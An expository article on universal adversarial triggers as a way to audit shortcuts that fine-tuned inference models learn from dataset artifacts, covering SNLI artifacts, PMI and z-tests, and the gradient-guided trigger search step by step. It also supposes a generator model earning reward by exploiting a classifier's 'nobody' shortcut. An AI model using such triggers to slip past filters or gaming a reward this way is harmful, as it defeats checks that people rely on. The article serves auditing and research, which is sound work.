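# Universal triggers as a test for shortcuts that fine-tuned models learn from dataset artifacts

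## Inference datasets, shortcuts and universal triggers

A universal trigger is a short, fixed string of text that pushes a machine-learning model towards one chosen output, whatever input it accompanies. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) described an automated search for such strings and presented them as both a security risk and a way to analyse models. Anyone who knows the right string could, for example, paste it into a fake news article to get the article past a filter. The search is useful for analysis because it can reveal flaws in the training data that models have learned. On one well-studied language task, most of the strings it returned were words that gave away the correct answer in the training data because of how people had written that data.

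That suggests auditors could use trigger searches to find out which unintended rules a model has learned in fine-tuning, the further training that fits an existing model to a particular task or behaviour. How far the 2019 result supports this use depends on the task and its data.

### The task and how people wrote its data

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is neutral.

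*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an example with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" must be true if the premise is, so its label is entailment. The hypothesis "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" may or may not be true, so it is neutral. The hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" contradicts the premise.

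In natural language inference, a label describes the relation between a premise and a hypothesis. Without the premise, there should be no good way to tell which label a hypothesis has, except where general knowledge is enough. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) treats dependence on both sentences as close to a minimum requirement for inference.

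The example comes from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. Earlier hand-labelled challenge sets each held fewer than a thousand examples, far too few to train a neural network. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 pairs by paying about 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw only a photo's caption and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise and the new ones became the hypotheses. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used much the same method for MultiNLI, with 387 annotators and 433,000 pairs. Their premises came from ten genres, including telephone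 calls, travel guides and the 9/11 Commission report.

Here the workers started from a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, whereas in most labelling work a person labels existing text. Any habit that workers followed more often when writing false sentences than true ones therefore became a clue to the label.

The workers relied on a few habits when writing these sentences. To contradict a caption quickly, they could add a negation such as "not" or "nobody", or say that the people in the photo were asleep. To write something certainly true, they could make the details more general, changing a dog to an animal or a beach to "outdoors". For a sentence that might be true, they could add a purpose that the caption left out, such as the bamboo seller's need to provide for a family. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, and Gururangan and colleagues think that the worked example primed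 the workers. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, it gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence, and its possibly true sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick".

Annotation artifacts are patterns that predict the label only because of how people made the data. In SNLI, these artifacts are strong enough that a simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses labelled 67% of them correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

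Bowman and colleagues checked their data by giving about a tenth of the pairs to four more workers each, and in 98% of cases at least three of the five labels agreed. But this check looked at pairs one at a time, and Gururangan and colleagues point out that an artifact does not make any single pair wrong. The sentence about the woman not taking money, for example, is a valid contradiction. The problem appears only when thousands of contradictions use the same few words. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports similar giveaways in hypotheses that language models wrote, so replacing the crowd workers does not remove the problem.

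### A pattern, a reliance and a goal

Three claims each need separate evidence: that the data contain an artifact, that the model has learned a shortcut, and that the model has the wrong goal. The word "nobody" can illustrate all three.

Poliak and colleagues found 52 occurrences of "nobody" in the SNLI hypotheses they tallied, all in contradictions. This pattern is in the dataset's sentences and labels and does not depend on any model trained on them.

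A model relies on "nobody" if its answers depend on the word where they should not. One way to test this is to add or remove the word without changing how the two sentences relate, and see whether the answer changes. A model that relies on the word has learned a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The "nobody" rule fits this definition because it scores well on SNLI's test set, whose hypotheses were written by workers with the same habits as those who wrote the training set.

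A model may not rely on a pattern even when that pattern is strong in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, looked at MultiNLI pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of a contradiction are about ten times as high in these pairs as in the rest. Yet after training on MultiNLI, neither BERT nor RoBERTa, two language models from the late 2010s, used this pattern as a shortcut. RoBERTa also did not use three contradiction cues that BERT had learned from the same data. Counting words in the training set therefore cannot establish that a particular model relies on a pattern.

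An NLI classifier only labels its input, so it seems a stretch to say it has goals. But suppose someone trains a second model to write sentences that contradict a given premise, and uses the classifier's label as the reward. If the classifier relies on "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, the second model can get reward by starting every sentence with that word. If it keeps doing this with unfamiliar premises, finds ways to fit the word in when the format makes it awkward, and does so even though it could write a proper contradiction, it would be reasonable to call using "nobody" a spurious goal, meaning an aim that was correlated with reward in training but that no one intended.

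The emphasis on ability comes from work on game-playing agents. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right end. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully and ran to the right end, often past the coin. It had kept its skills and was using them for something other than what the training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea to every kind of machine learning and adds a condition, that the model must also be capable of the intended behaviour in the new setting. (The coin game differs from the imagined writer in one respect. The game's reward was correct and merely coincided with the right-hand wall, whereas the writer's reward is itself faulty. An unintended aim can come out of either.)

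*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used an NLI classifier as a reward, training a model to write summaries that the classifier would judge to follow from the source article. The share of summaries that passed the classifier's check rose from 64% to 95%. The summaries also became about a fifth shorter and took more of their words from the article. Human raters found far more of them faithful to the source than before, so the classifier was most likely rewarding actual faithfulness. The result doesn't demonstrate that the model learned a spurious goal, but it shows how a classifier's shortcut could affect another model trained on its judgments.

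In ordinary classifiers, a goal is hard to distinguish from a feature, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. A trigger that works on an NLI model is therefore evidence that the model relies on a feature. Showing that the model has a goal requires a further argument, and usually a different experiment.

### "Nobody" as a universal trigger

Wallace and colleagues added the word "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis in every entailment pair in the SNLI test set. In a pair such as "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and "Some men are playing a sport", the premise stayed the same and the hypothesis became "nobody Some men are playing a sport". One model had labelled 89% of the original pairs correctly, but it labelled 99.43% of the altered pairs as contradictions.

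"Nobody" is a negation, and the altered sentence no longer clearly follows from the premise, but it is closer to a garbled sentence than to a contradiction. The search also returned contradiction triggers that are not negations, such as "cats". That word probably signals contradiction in SNLI because so many of the original photos showed dogs, and a worker who needed a false caption could change the dog to a cat.

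The search used the model's internals, a batch of examples and a target label, but no list of artifacts or word counts. Even so, one of the triggers it found, "nobody", has the strongest statistical tie to contradiction of any word in SNLI, and most of the other triggers rank very high too. Can the same search also find shortcuts that no one has listed yet?

The SNLI result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gururangan, Poliak and their colleagues had published lists of giveaway words a year earlier and Wallace and colleagues could check their triggers against them. An auditor with a newly fine-tuned model has no such list. Counting words in the training data would also have found "nobody", with little effort. A trigger search is worth running only if it adds something to the count, for instance by working when the training data are unavailable or by identifying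 which of many patterns the model actually uses. The models of 2019 also learned most of what they knew from SNLI itself, on top of pretrained word representations, while a language model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning. A search may therefore find patterns from that earlier training instead of shortcuts learned from the fine-tuning dataset.

### What a useful audit has to do

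Auditing a model now usually means more than looking for giveaway words. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an AI investigator try to work out what was wrong with each. A trigger search is much narrower, but the standard is the same, which is whether the tool helps someone who doesn't know what is wrong with a model find the right answer.

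In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured how much image classifiers rely on a known shortcut. They added a marker, such as a hospital tag on X-rays, to the training images of one class so that they knew what the trained model relied on. To confirm this, they added the marker to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often its prediction switched to the marked class. The equivalent measure for text is a trigger's attack success rate. They also tested several methods for explaining a model's decisions, including heat maps of the pixels that mattered. Some methods identified a visible marker when the user already knew to look for it. None was reliable when the user did not know, and the heat maps could also suggest that a model relied on a marker when it did not. In a study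 with 200 participants, no method helped people spot the faulty models without advance knowledge of the marker.

By the same standards, a useful trigger search should find real shortcuts, miss few others, raise few false alarms, and return results that a person can read.

Here, a shortcut is real if the model relies on it and learned it from a pattern in its training data that is not part of the task. A trigger's high success rate does not show that it exploits such a shortcut. Models also have weaknesses that correspond to no identifiable pattern, and a search for the most effective trigger does not exclude them.

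False alarms, meaning triggers that don't reveal a shortcut, can lower accuracy just as much as triggers that do. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the search on a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It returned "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 9%. The attack worked, but an auditor learns almost nothing from it, because such a classifier should respond to insults. It is easy to overlook how much false alarms matter when the scoring ignores them. In AuditBench, the investigator makes ten guesses and succeeds if any one of them is right, so it is not penalized for the nine wrong ones.

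Shortcuts that a trigger search misses are harder to see because they do not appear in its results, but one kind of miss is predictable. Hypotheses that follow from a premise tend to reuse its words, and a model can learn to predict entailment from word overlap alone. No fixed string can reuse the words of every premise, so a universal trigger cannot exploit this shortcut, as Wallace and colleagues recognised.

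People can act on a trigger only if they can understand what it reveals. The trigger "nobody" points to a rule that a person can state, check against the data and try to correct. Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model propose candidate shortcuts as explicit rules with plain English descriptions, which offers the same advantage. By contrast, Wallace and colleagues described the triggers they found for the text generator GPT-2 as "nonsensical". Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool surfaced the right clues, their investigator sometimes could not tell them from noise or failed to turn them into a hypothesis.

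Barring a search from using obvious sentiment words can also make the resulting trigger harder to interpret. When Wallace and colleagues attacked their own film-review classifier, they excluded a long list of such words to avoid triggers like "sucks". The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding those three words to the start of positive reviews reduced accuracy on them from 86% to 29%, but it is unclear what rule the model had learned.

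## What statistics of the training data show

The "nobody" trigger came from a trained model, but the pattern behind it was already in SNLI. Two methods that take little compute can find such patterns from the sentences and labels alone. An auditor can train a classifier on only part of each input and measure its accuracy, or count how often each word appears with each label.

### Guessing the label without the premise

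The classifier that labelled 67% of SNLI's hypotheses correctly without their premises was fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Gururangan and colleagues ran the same test, called a hypothesis-only baseline, on MultiNLI, where the labels were harder to predict. FastText scored 53.9% on the test set with the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on the one with new genres, while always choosing the most common label scored about 35%. Two other classifiers gave similar results, so the signal did not depend on the choice of program.

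Some of that signal is in sentence length. Half of SNLI's neutral hypotheses have nine words or more, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer, probably because workers often made an entailment by deleting words from the caption. A universal trigger can only add words, so a trigger search cannot expose the link between short sentences and entailment.

Poliak and colleagues ran hypothesis-only baselines on ten datasets, using a recurrent neural network. They grouped the datasets by how the hypotheses were produced. In "elicited" datasets, people wrote each hypothesis to fit a label. In "judged" datasets, people labelled pairs that a program had put together. "Recast" datasets are automatic conversions of data from other language tasks.

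| Dataset | Type | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (same genres) | Elicited | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Recast | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Judged | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Judged | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Recast | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| Add-one RTE | Judged | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Judged | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | Recast | 50.0% | 50.0% |
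| MPE | Judged | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The classifier beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets. On the other four, it gave every example the most common label. SNLI has by far the largest gap, which is consistent with the idea that writing hypotheses to fit a label creates artifacts. But SPR's hypotheses were not written to fit a label, and its gap of 21 points is about as large as MultiNLI's.

SPR's gap arises because the classifier has picked up a regularity of the real world, which Poliak and colleagues distinguish from a statistical accident. SPR's hypotheses assert that someone or something in an event had a certain property, for example that "experts" or "the campaign" were sentient. A reader can judge both without the premise, because experts are sentient and campaigns are not.

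FN+ has something closer to a true artifact. It uses sentences in which a program had replaced one word with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements often broke the grammar. In a sample of hypotheses that the classifier correctly labelled as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of those it correctly labelled as entailed. A list of suspicious words would not have revealed this pattern, because few common words in FN+ are strongly associated with one label.

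A high score on partial input therefore shows that the answer is predictable from that part, but not why. The reason is harder to find when the classifier is more capable. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) looked at language models that answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. Some used shallow tricks, but others inferred the missing question and then solved it, a skill that might reasonably earn credit on the test. FastText is too simple to do this, so its 67% is easier to interpret.

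### Which words give the label away

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(word, label) = ln [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by p(word) gives a form that is easier to use, ln [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]. The numerator is now the share of hypotheses containing the word that have the label, and the denominator is the label's share of the whole dataset. SNLI's three labels are nearly equally common, so p(label) is about 1/3.

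If 96% of the hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions, the word's PMI with contradiction is ln(0.96 / 0.333), or about 1.06. The maximum is ln 3, about 1.10, for a word that occurs only in contradictions, and a word spread evenly over the labels has a PMI of zero.

The real share depends on the sample. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports 99.7% for "Nobody" with a capital letter in SNLI's training set, while *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* reports 93% for a subset of the same data. The word is a weaker clue in MultiNLI, where the share is 77.1%, which gives a PMI of about 0.84.

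PMI scores are too high for rare words. A word that occurs only once has all its occurrences under one label, so it gets the maximum score. An uncorrected ranking would put every misspelling and one-off name above "nobody". Gururangan and colleagues corrected for this by adding 100 to the raw counts. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, then has counts of 101, 100 and 100 for the three labels, and its PMI falls from 1.10 to less than 0.01. A word with 960 of its 1,000 occurrences in contradictions has 1,060 out of 1,300 after smoothing, and still scores 0.89. A cruder remedy is to ignore words below a minimum count, which Poliak and colleagues set at five and Liu and colleagues at fifty.

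Even the best giveaway words appear in very little of the data. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* used 133,629 SNLI pairs for training, in which "nobody" occurs 592 times and "sleeping" 1,747 times. In the same paper, a simple classifier given only the ten most informative words barely beat the baseline on SNLI. Most of the 67% must come from many weaker clues, some longer than a word. For example, the pattern "There", any single word, then "no" signals a contradiction 96% of the time in SNLI. A classifier that Liu and colleagues built on patterns of up to three words scored 64.4% on SNLI, compared with 60.2% for one built on single words.

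A trigger search looks for one string, such as "nobody", that is strong enough to override everything else in the input. Many weak clues that together determine the predictions on thousands of examples may never produce a trigger, so hypothesis-only accuracy can reveal a problem that a trigger search would understate.

### Words that ought to predict the label

PMI ranks words but sets no threshold above which a word counts as an artifact. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a strict one. They argued that in a language-understanding task, no single word should carry any information about the label, because the meaning of a sentence comes from how its words combine. They called a task that meets this condition a competency problem. If one word predicts the label, a model can score well on the dataset without understanding how sentences work.

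They also modelled how real data come to violate it. For example, a task with two labels might have a pool of examples in which "amazing" is equally common under both. People draw examples from the pool, but when they draw a negative example containing "amazing", they put it back with probability r and draw again. The share of collected examples with "amazing" that are positive is then 1/(2 − r). This is one half when r = 0 and two thirds when r = 0.5, and it approaches 1 as r approaches 1. The share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data from the same people does not reduce the bias and only makes it easier to detect.

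To detect it, Gardner and colleagues used a standard test for proportions:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the observed share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. The result is the distance between the two shares, measured in standard errors.

If a word occurs 1,000 times in a dataset with three balanced labels, half the time in contradictions, the expected share is 1/3, the standard error is √(0.222 / 1,000), or about 0.0149, and z is 0.167 / 0.0149, or about 11. SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, and testing that many at the usual thresholds would produce many false positives, so Gardner and colleagues divided their 1% significance level by 28,000. That requires a z of about 5, which this word easily exceeds. Its PMI is only ln 1.5, or 0.41,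 so it would rank far below "nobody" by that measure. By contrast, a word that occurs ten times, always in contradictions, has the maximum PMI before smoothing but fails the test because its z is only 4.5.

On SNLI the test picked out many more words than PMI rankings had. The two strongest for the neutral label were "for" and "to", and the strongest for entailment was "there". "To" introduces the purposes in neutral sentences, and "There" opened the entailment in the workers' example, though none of these words would look suspicious on a list.

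The z-statistic has the opposite weakness to PMI. It grows with the square root of n, so very common words pass the significance test with tiny imbalances. A word that occurs 100,000 times in SNLI would need only 34.1% of its occurrences under one label, compared with 33.3% under an even split. A high z means that the imbalance is not a fluke, but it is little indication of whether the imbalance is big enough to matter. An auditor would want both statistics, but PMI is the more natural guide to which words might work as universal triggers, as Gardner and colleagues also say.

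The assumption that no word should predict the label is plausible for inference, where the label describes a relation between two sentences, but much less plausible for sentiment. "Amazing" predicts a positive film review because it is a word of praise. Gardner and colleagues accept that a practical system should use this cue, but hold that a test of understanding should not reward its use, since "amazing" also appears in sarcasm and after "not".

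Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied with the example sentence "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive labels, and the two words will be equally spurious by the word test. But changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment the same, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. It is also easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who think "amazing" is an insult. Eisenstein therefore treats a correlation between a word and the label as necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation worth worrying about. Distinguishing "pizza" from "amazing" takes knowledge of the task that no statistic of the dataset supplies.

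For auditing, Eisenstein's argument is stronger. A z-test on film reviews would return a long list of ordinary praise and insults with a few real artifacts among them, much as the trigger search on film reviews returned "sucks lifeless lifeless". One experiment in *Competency Problems* points the same way. It compared word statistics before and after people edited examples by hand. In a set of yes-or-no questions, the edits left very few words with a statistically significant link to the label. In film reviews, they made no visible difference. Gardner and colleagues attribute this to the editors reversing the label every time, when the paper's theory calls for reversing it about half the time. A simpler possible explanation is that edited reviews still have to use words like "amazing" to be positive.

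Balancing the words would not remove every shortcut either. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a sentiment dataset of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so every PMI and every z is zero. A model can still get all four phrases right by memorising the pairs, and will then probably label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this, but then longer combinations need balancing, and a dataset balanced for every combination leaves a model nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that so much balancing is desirable, since some of these correlations are common sense, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift.

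### When a partial-input baseline fails

The four phrases show that a dataset can pass a check based on word counts and still contain an exploitable pattern. Hypothesis-only baselines can also miss such patterns. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with a deliberately absurd version of SNLI. They made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. "Animals are outdoors" now appeared once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance, because each hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a model that receives both sentences can label every example correctly by reading the label in the premise.

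A premise-only baseline would catch that trick, so Feng and colleagues built a version that neither a premise-only nor a hypothesis-only baseline can detect. They added one code letter to each premise and one to each hypothesis so that the two letters together determine the label, but neither predicts it alone. A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. C and E are each paired with the same three letters, but with the labels in a different order.

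Real data contain milder cases. Feng and colleagues trained a version of BERT on only the hypotheses in SNLI, and it scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise to the input raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the noun solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis alone had not. One was the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", whose premise ended in "camera". The classifier guessed entailment from the hypothesis alone but correctly chose contradiction when it also had the noun, presumably because people in SNLI's photos usually smile at cameras. The words "camera" and "crying" don't contradict each other, so this is a shortcut, and no hypothesis-only test could find it.

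A high score on partial input is therefore evidence of a problem, or at least something to explain, but a low score rules out only the patterns that the classifier could have learned from the part it received. Dataset makers still rely on low scores. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-5.2 to write inference pairs about Southeast Asian culture. In a pilot, they found frequent words that were associated with particular labels, so they banned those words, along with simple negations in contradictions and hedges such as "might" in neutral sentences. They then kept only the pairs that both a word-counting classifier and a standard NLI model got wrong, which were 2.07% of the pairs in the first round.

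The hypothesis-only classifiers they tried on the finished data had F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 21–29%, no better than guessing among three labels, and they took this as a sign that the data were clean. These scores make an obvious clue to the label in the hypotheses less likely, but they have no bearing on patterns like "camera" and "crying", which depend on both sentences. The filtering could even have introduced new patterns. Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 that if someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

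### Artifacts in model-written data

*SEA-NLI* needed those precautions because hypotheses written by language models otherwise give away their labels more than human-written ones do. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models nearly the same instructions as SNLI's workers and had them write new hypotheses for about a third of the original captions. They then trained a BERT classifier on each set of hypotheses alone. It scored 72% on the human-written set, 86% on Mistral 7B's, 91% on Llama 2 70B's and 96% on GPT-4's.

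The models repeated the crowd workers' habits, but with much less variety. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions. Mistral often used "sitting on a bench" instead. Other clues came from the prompt. "Someone", which opened the example of a neutral sentence in the instructions, occurs 4,092 times in Llama's hypotheses, almost always in neutral ones. These datasets therefore have a few very strong clues, whereas SNLI's are spread over a large vocabulary. A simple classifier using only ten words scored above 60% on each of them.

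The overlap between GPT-4's habits and human ones can also be measured. A classifier that Proebsting and Poliak trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on new human-written ones (72%). Checking the labels would not have revealed a problem with GPT-4's data, because in a sample of 300 pairs the two researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

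Newer models also leave such cues in the hypotheses they write. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) had Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 write hypotheses for sentences from Wikipedia pages that postdate 1 September 2026. Some prompts gave MultiNLI's instructions and examples, while others ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 54.3% on MultiNLI, 65.5% on new items from the first kind of prompt, and 41.9% on items from the second.

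Asking for cleaner data evidently helps a lot, but the 41.9% comes from only 148 items and from a classifier that had learned MultiNLI's cues. If the newer models produce cues of their own, as GPT-4 did with swimming pools, a classifier trained on older data would miss them. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) took similar steps to get cleaner Turkish inference data from another language model, capping the number of contradictions that used open negation and balancing word overlap across the labels.

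Much training data now comes from language models, and in that data a few words often give away the label. This makes word counts more useful for auditing a fine-tuned model. It may also help trigger searches, which work best with a few strong clues.

### What a count cannot settle

None of these statistics is measured on the model being audited. Researchers have tried two fairly simple ways to connect them to what the model learned, but neither is conclusive.

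Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into an easy part, the pairs that fastText labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a hard part, the rest. Three strong models of the time, trained on both premises and hypotheses, scored 92–93% on the easy part and 69–73% on the hard part. The gap suggests that the models relied on the same clues as fastText, though pairs with unusual hypotheses may also be harder in other ways. Even 69% is about twice the accuracy of guessing, so the models had also learned a good deal beyond those clues.

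Gardner and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on SNLI with single words, using each word once as the premise and once as the hypothesis, with no other text. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics and the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words raised the model's probability for their label by 8 to 15 percentage points on average, so the model had clearly learned something from how often words occur with each label. They concede that one-word inputs are very unnatural and that a model may treat a word differently within a sentence.

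Finding out which cues a model has learned requires editing full sentence pairs and comparing the model's answers before and after. Counts from the training data can't show this, because they are the same for every model trained on a dataset, and BERT and RoBERTa learned some different cues from MultiNLI.

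## How a trigger search works

A trigger search runs on one trained model, so it can give different results for two models trained on the same data. It returns a string that strongly pushes the model's predictions on a set of examples towards a target label, but it may not find the best such string.

Wallace and colleagues state the goal as finding the trigger t that minimises

E_x [ L(target, f(t; x)) ]

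Here x is an input, (t; x) is the same input with the trigger attached, and f is the model. L is the loss, which for a classifier is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the target label. If the target label is "contradiction" and the model gives it a probability of 0.10, the loss is 2.3. At 0.90, the loss is 0.1. E_x is the average over all inputs. Averaging makes the trigger universal, because a string that works on only a few inputs leaves the average loss high.

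The formula has no term for whether the trigger changes the correct answer or has any connection to the training data. An auditor who cares about either must account for it when setting up the search or interpreting the results.

### One round of the search

To search for a one-word trigger, an auditor could try every word. SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, and its development set has about 3,300 entailment pairs. That makes about 92 million combinations of word and pair, which would be slow but possible to test with a small model. For three-word triggers, there are about 22 trillion possible triggers, too many to try.

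The search therefore estimates the effect of each word before trying any. The estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to change single characters in news stories. In a story about the Soweto township's 100th birthday, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed a classifier's answer from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. *HotFlip* searched for the best change to one input at a time. Wallace and colleagues averaged the estimate over a batch of inputs, so the search favours words that work on most of them.

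The search goes as follows:

1. Choose a trigger length and fill every position with the word "the".
2. Attach this trigger to each example in a batch, run the model, and compute the average gradient of the loss with respect to each trigger word's embedding. (An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each of those numbers changed slightly.)
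3. Score every word in the vocabulary as a replacement, using the formula (e′ − e) · gradient, where e is the embedding of the current word and e′ that of the candidate. The score estimates how much the loss would change after the swap, so the most negative scores are the most promising.
4. Take the k best-scoring words, put each into the trigger in turn, and measure the actual loss on the batch.
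5. Keep the word with the lowest actual loss, and repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

Step 3 takes only one forward and one backward pass through the model, plus one dot product per candidate word. Without this step, the search would need a separate forward pass for every possible swap.

For triggers of several words, the search goes through the positions from left to right and can keep several partial triggers at each step, a technique called beam search. With a beam size of 5 and 20 candidates per position, it compares up to 100 strings at each position and keeps the best five. Wallace and colleagues found that this helped considerably when they attacked question-answering models but made little or no difference for classifiers. They therefore used simple settings for SNLI, with a one-word trigger starting from "the", 40 candidates and a beam size of 1. They also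 averaged the gradients of two different models, which favours words that work on both. Someone auditing a single model would probably skip the averaging, since it could hide a rule that only that model has learned.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The vocabulary has three words, each with a two-number embedding. The batch contains two entailment pairs, the target label is contradiction, and the current trigger is "the", which gives an average loss of 2.3. The gradients for the two pairs are (−2, 1) and (−1, 0), so the average gradient is (−1.5, 0.5).

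| Word | Embedding | Difference from "the" | Score | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0.2, 0.1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| nobody | (1.0, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.2) | −1.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| cats | (1.2, −0.1) | (1.0, −0.2) | −1.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The score for "cats" is 1.0 × (−1.5) + (−0.2) × 0.5 = −1.6, which makes it the best replacement according to the estimate. But when the search tries both words on the batch, "nobody" lowers the loss to 0.4 and "cats" only to 1.4, so "nobody" becomes the new trigger. The next round computes a new gradient at "nobody" and scores the vocabulary again.

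The estimate can be this wrong because a gradient describes only small changes, and swapping one word for another is a large one. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured the problem in a descendant of this search, which they used to find text that strongly activates particular internal features of the language model Gemma 2 2B rather than to attack a classifier. Among swaps drawn from the 1,024 best-scoring tokens, the ones that helped were spread almost evenly over the ranking, although the biggest gains were more common near the top. The gradient is evidently good enough to make a shortlist but not to choose from it, which fits with Wallace and colleagues' finding that checking more candidates greatly improved their triggers.

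### What the search should find in the simplest case

Suppose the model under attack is a naive Bayes classifier that sees only the hypothesis. This is about the simplest text classifier there is. It treats the words as independent pieces of evidence once the label is known, so that

p(c | hypothesis) ∝ p(c) × p(w₁ | c) × p(w₂ | c) × …

where c is a label and w₁, w₂ and so on are the words. To compare two labels, c and c′, divide one such product by the other and take logarithms:

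log-odds of c over c′ = ln [ p(c) / p(c′) ] + Σ ln [ p(wᵢ | c) / p(wᵢ | c′) ]

Adding a trigger word w to the hypothesis adds one more term to the sum, ln [ p(w | c) / p(w | c′) ]. The PMI of w and c can also be written as ln [ p(w | c) / p(w) ], and when one PMI is subtracted from another for the same word, p(w) cancels. The shift in the log-odds is therefore

PMI(w, c) − PMI(w, c′)

This shift is the same for every hypothesis, so in this model every word is a universal trigger of some strength. With only two labels, a larger shift towards the target lowers the loss on every input, so the word that minimises the search objective is the one with the largest shift, which is also the strongest artifact. With three labels, the target has to score higher than both of the others, so the best word has a high PMI with the target and a low PMI with the other two.

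For example, *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (Verma and Agarwal, 2024) found that 96% of the SNLI hypotheses with "nobody" were contradictions. If the other 4% split evenly between the remaining labels, the word's PMI is 1.06 with contradiction and −2.81 with entailment. The difference is 3.87, so adding "nobody" multiplies the odds of contradiction over entailment by 48. If the classifier had given a hypothesis 20 times as much probability of entailment as of contradiction, it would now label it a contradiction. Rare words distort this shift as they distort a PMI ranking, and smoothing the counts corrects both.

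This derivation is only an illustration, and a neural network can depart from it. Naive Bayes ignores word order, and its best three-word trigger is the best single word repeated three times. Order matters a great deal to some neural models. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words of a trigger for "why" questions, its success rate fell from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%. A network that uses the premise can also respond to the same word differently in different pairs, so a strong artifact may fail on some of them.

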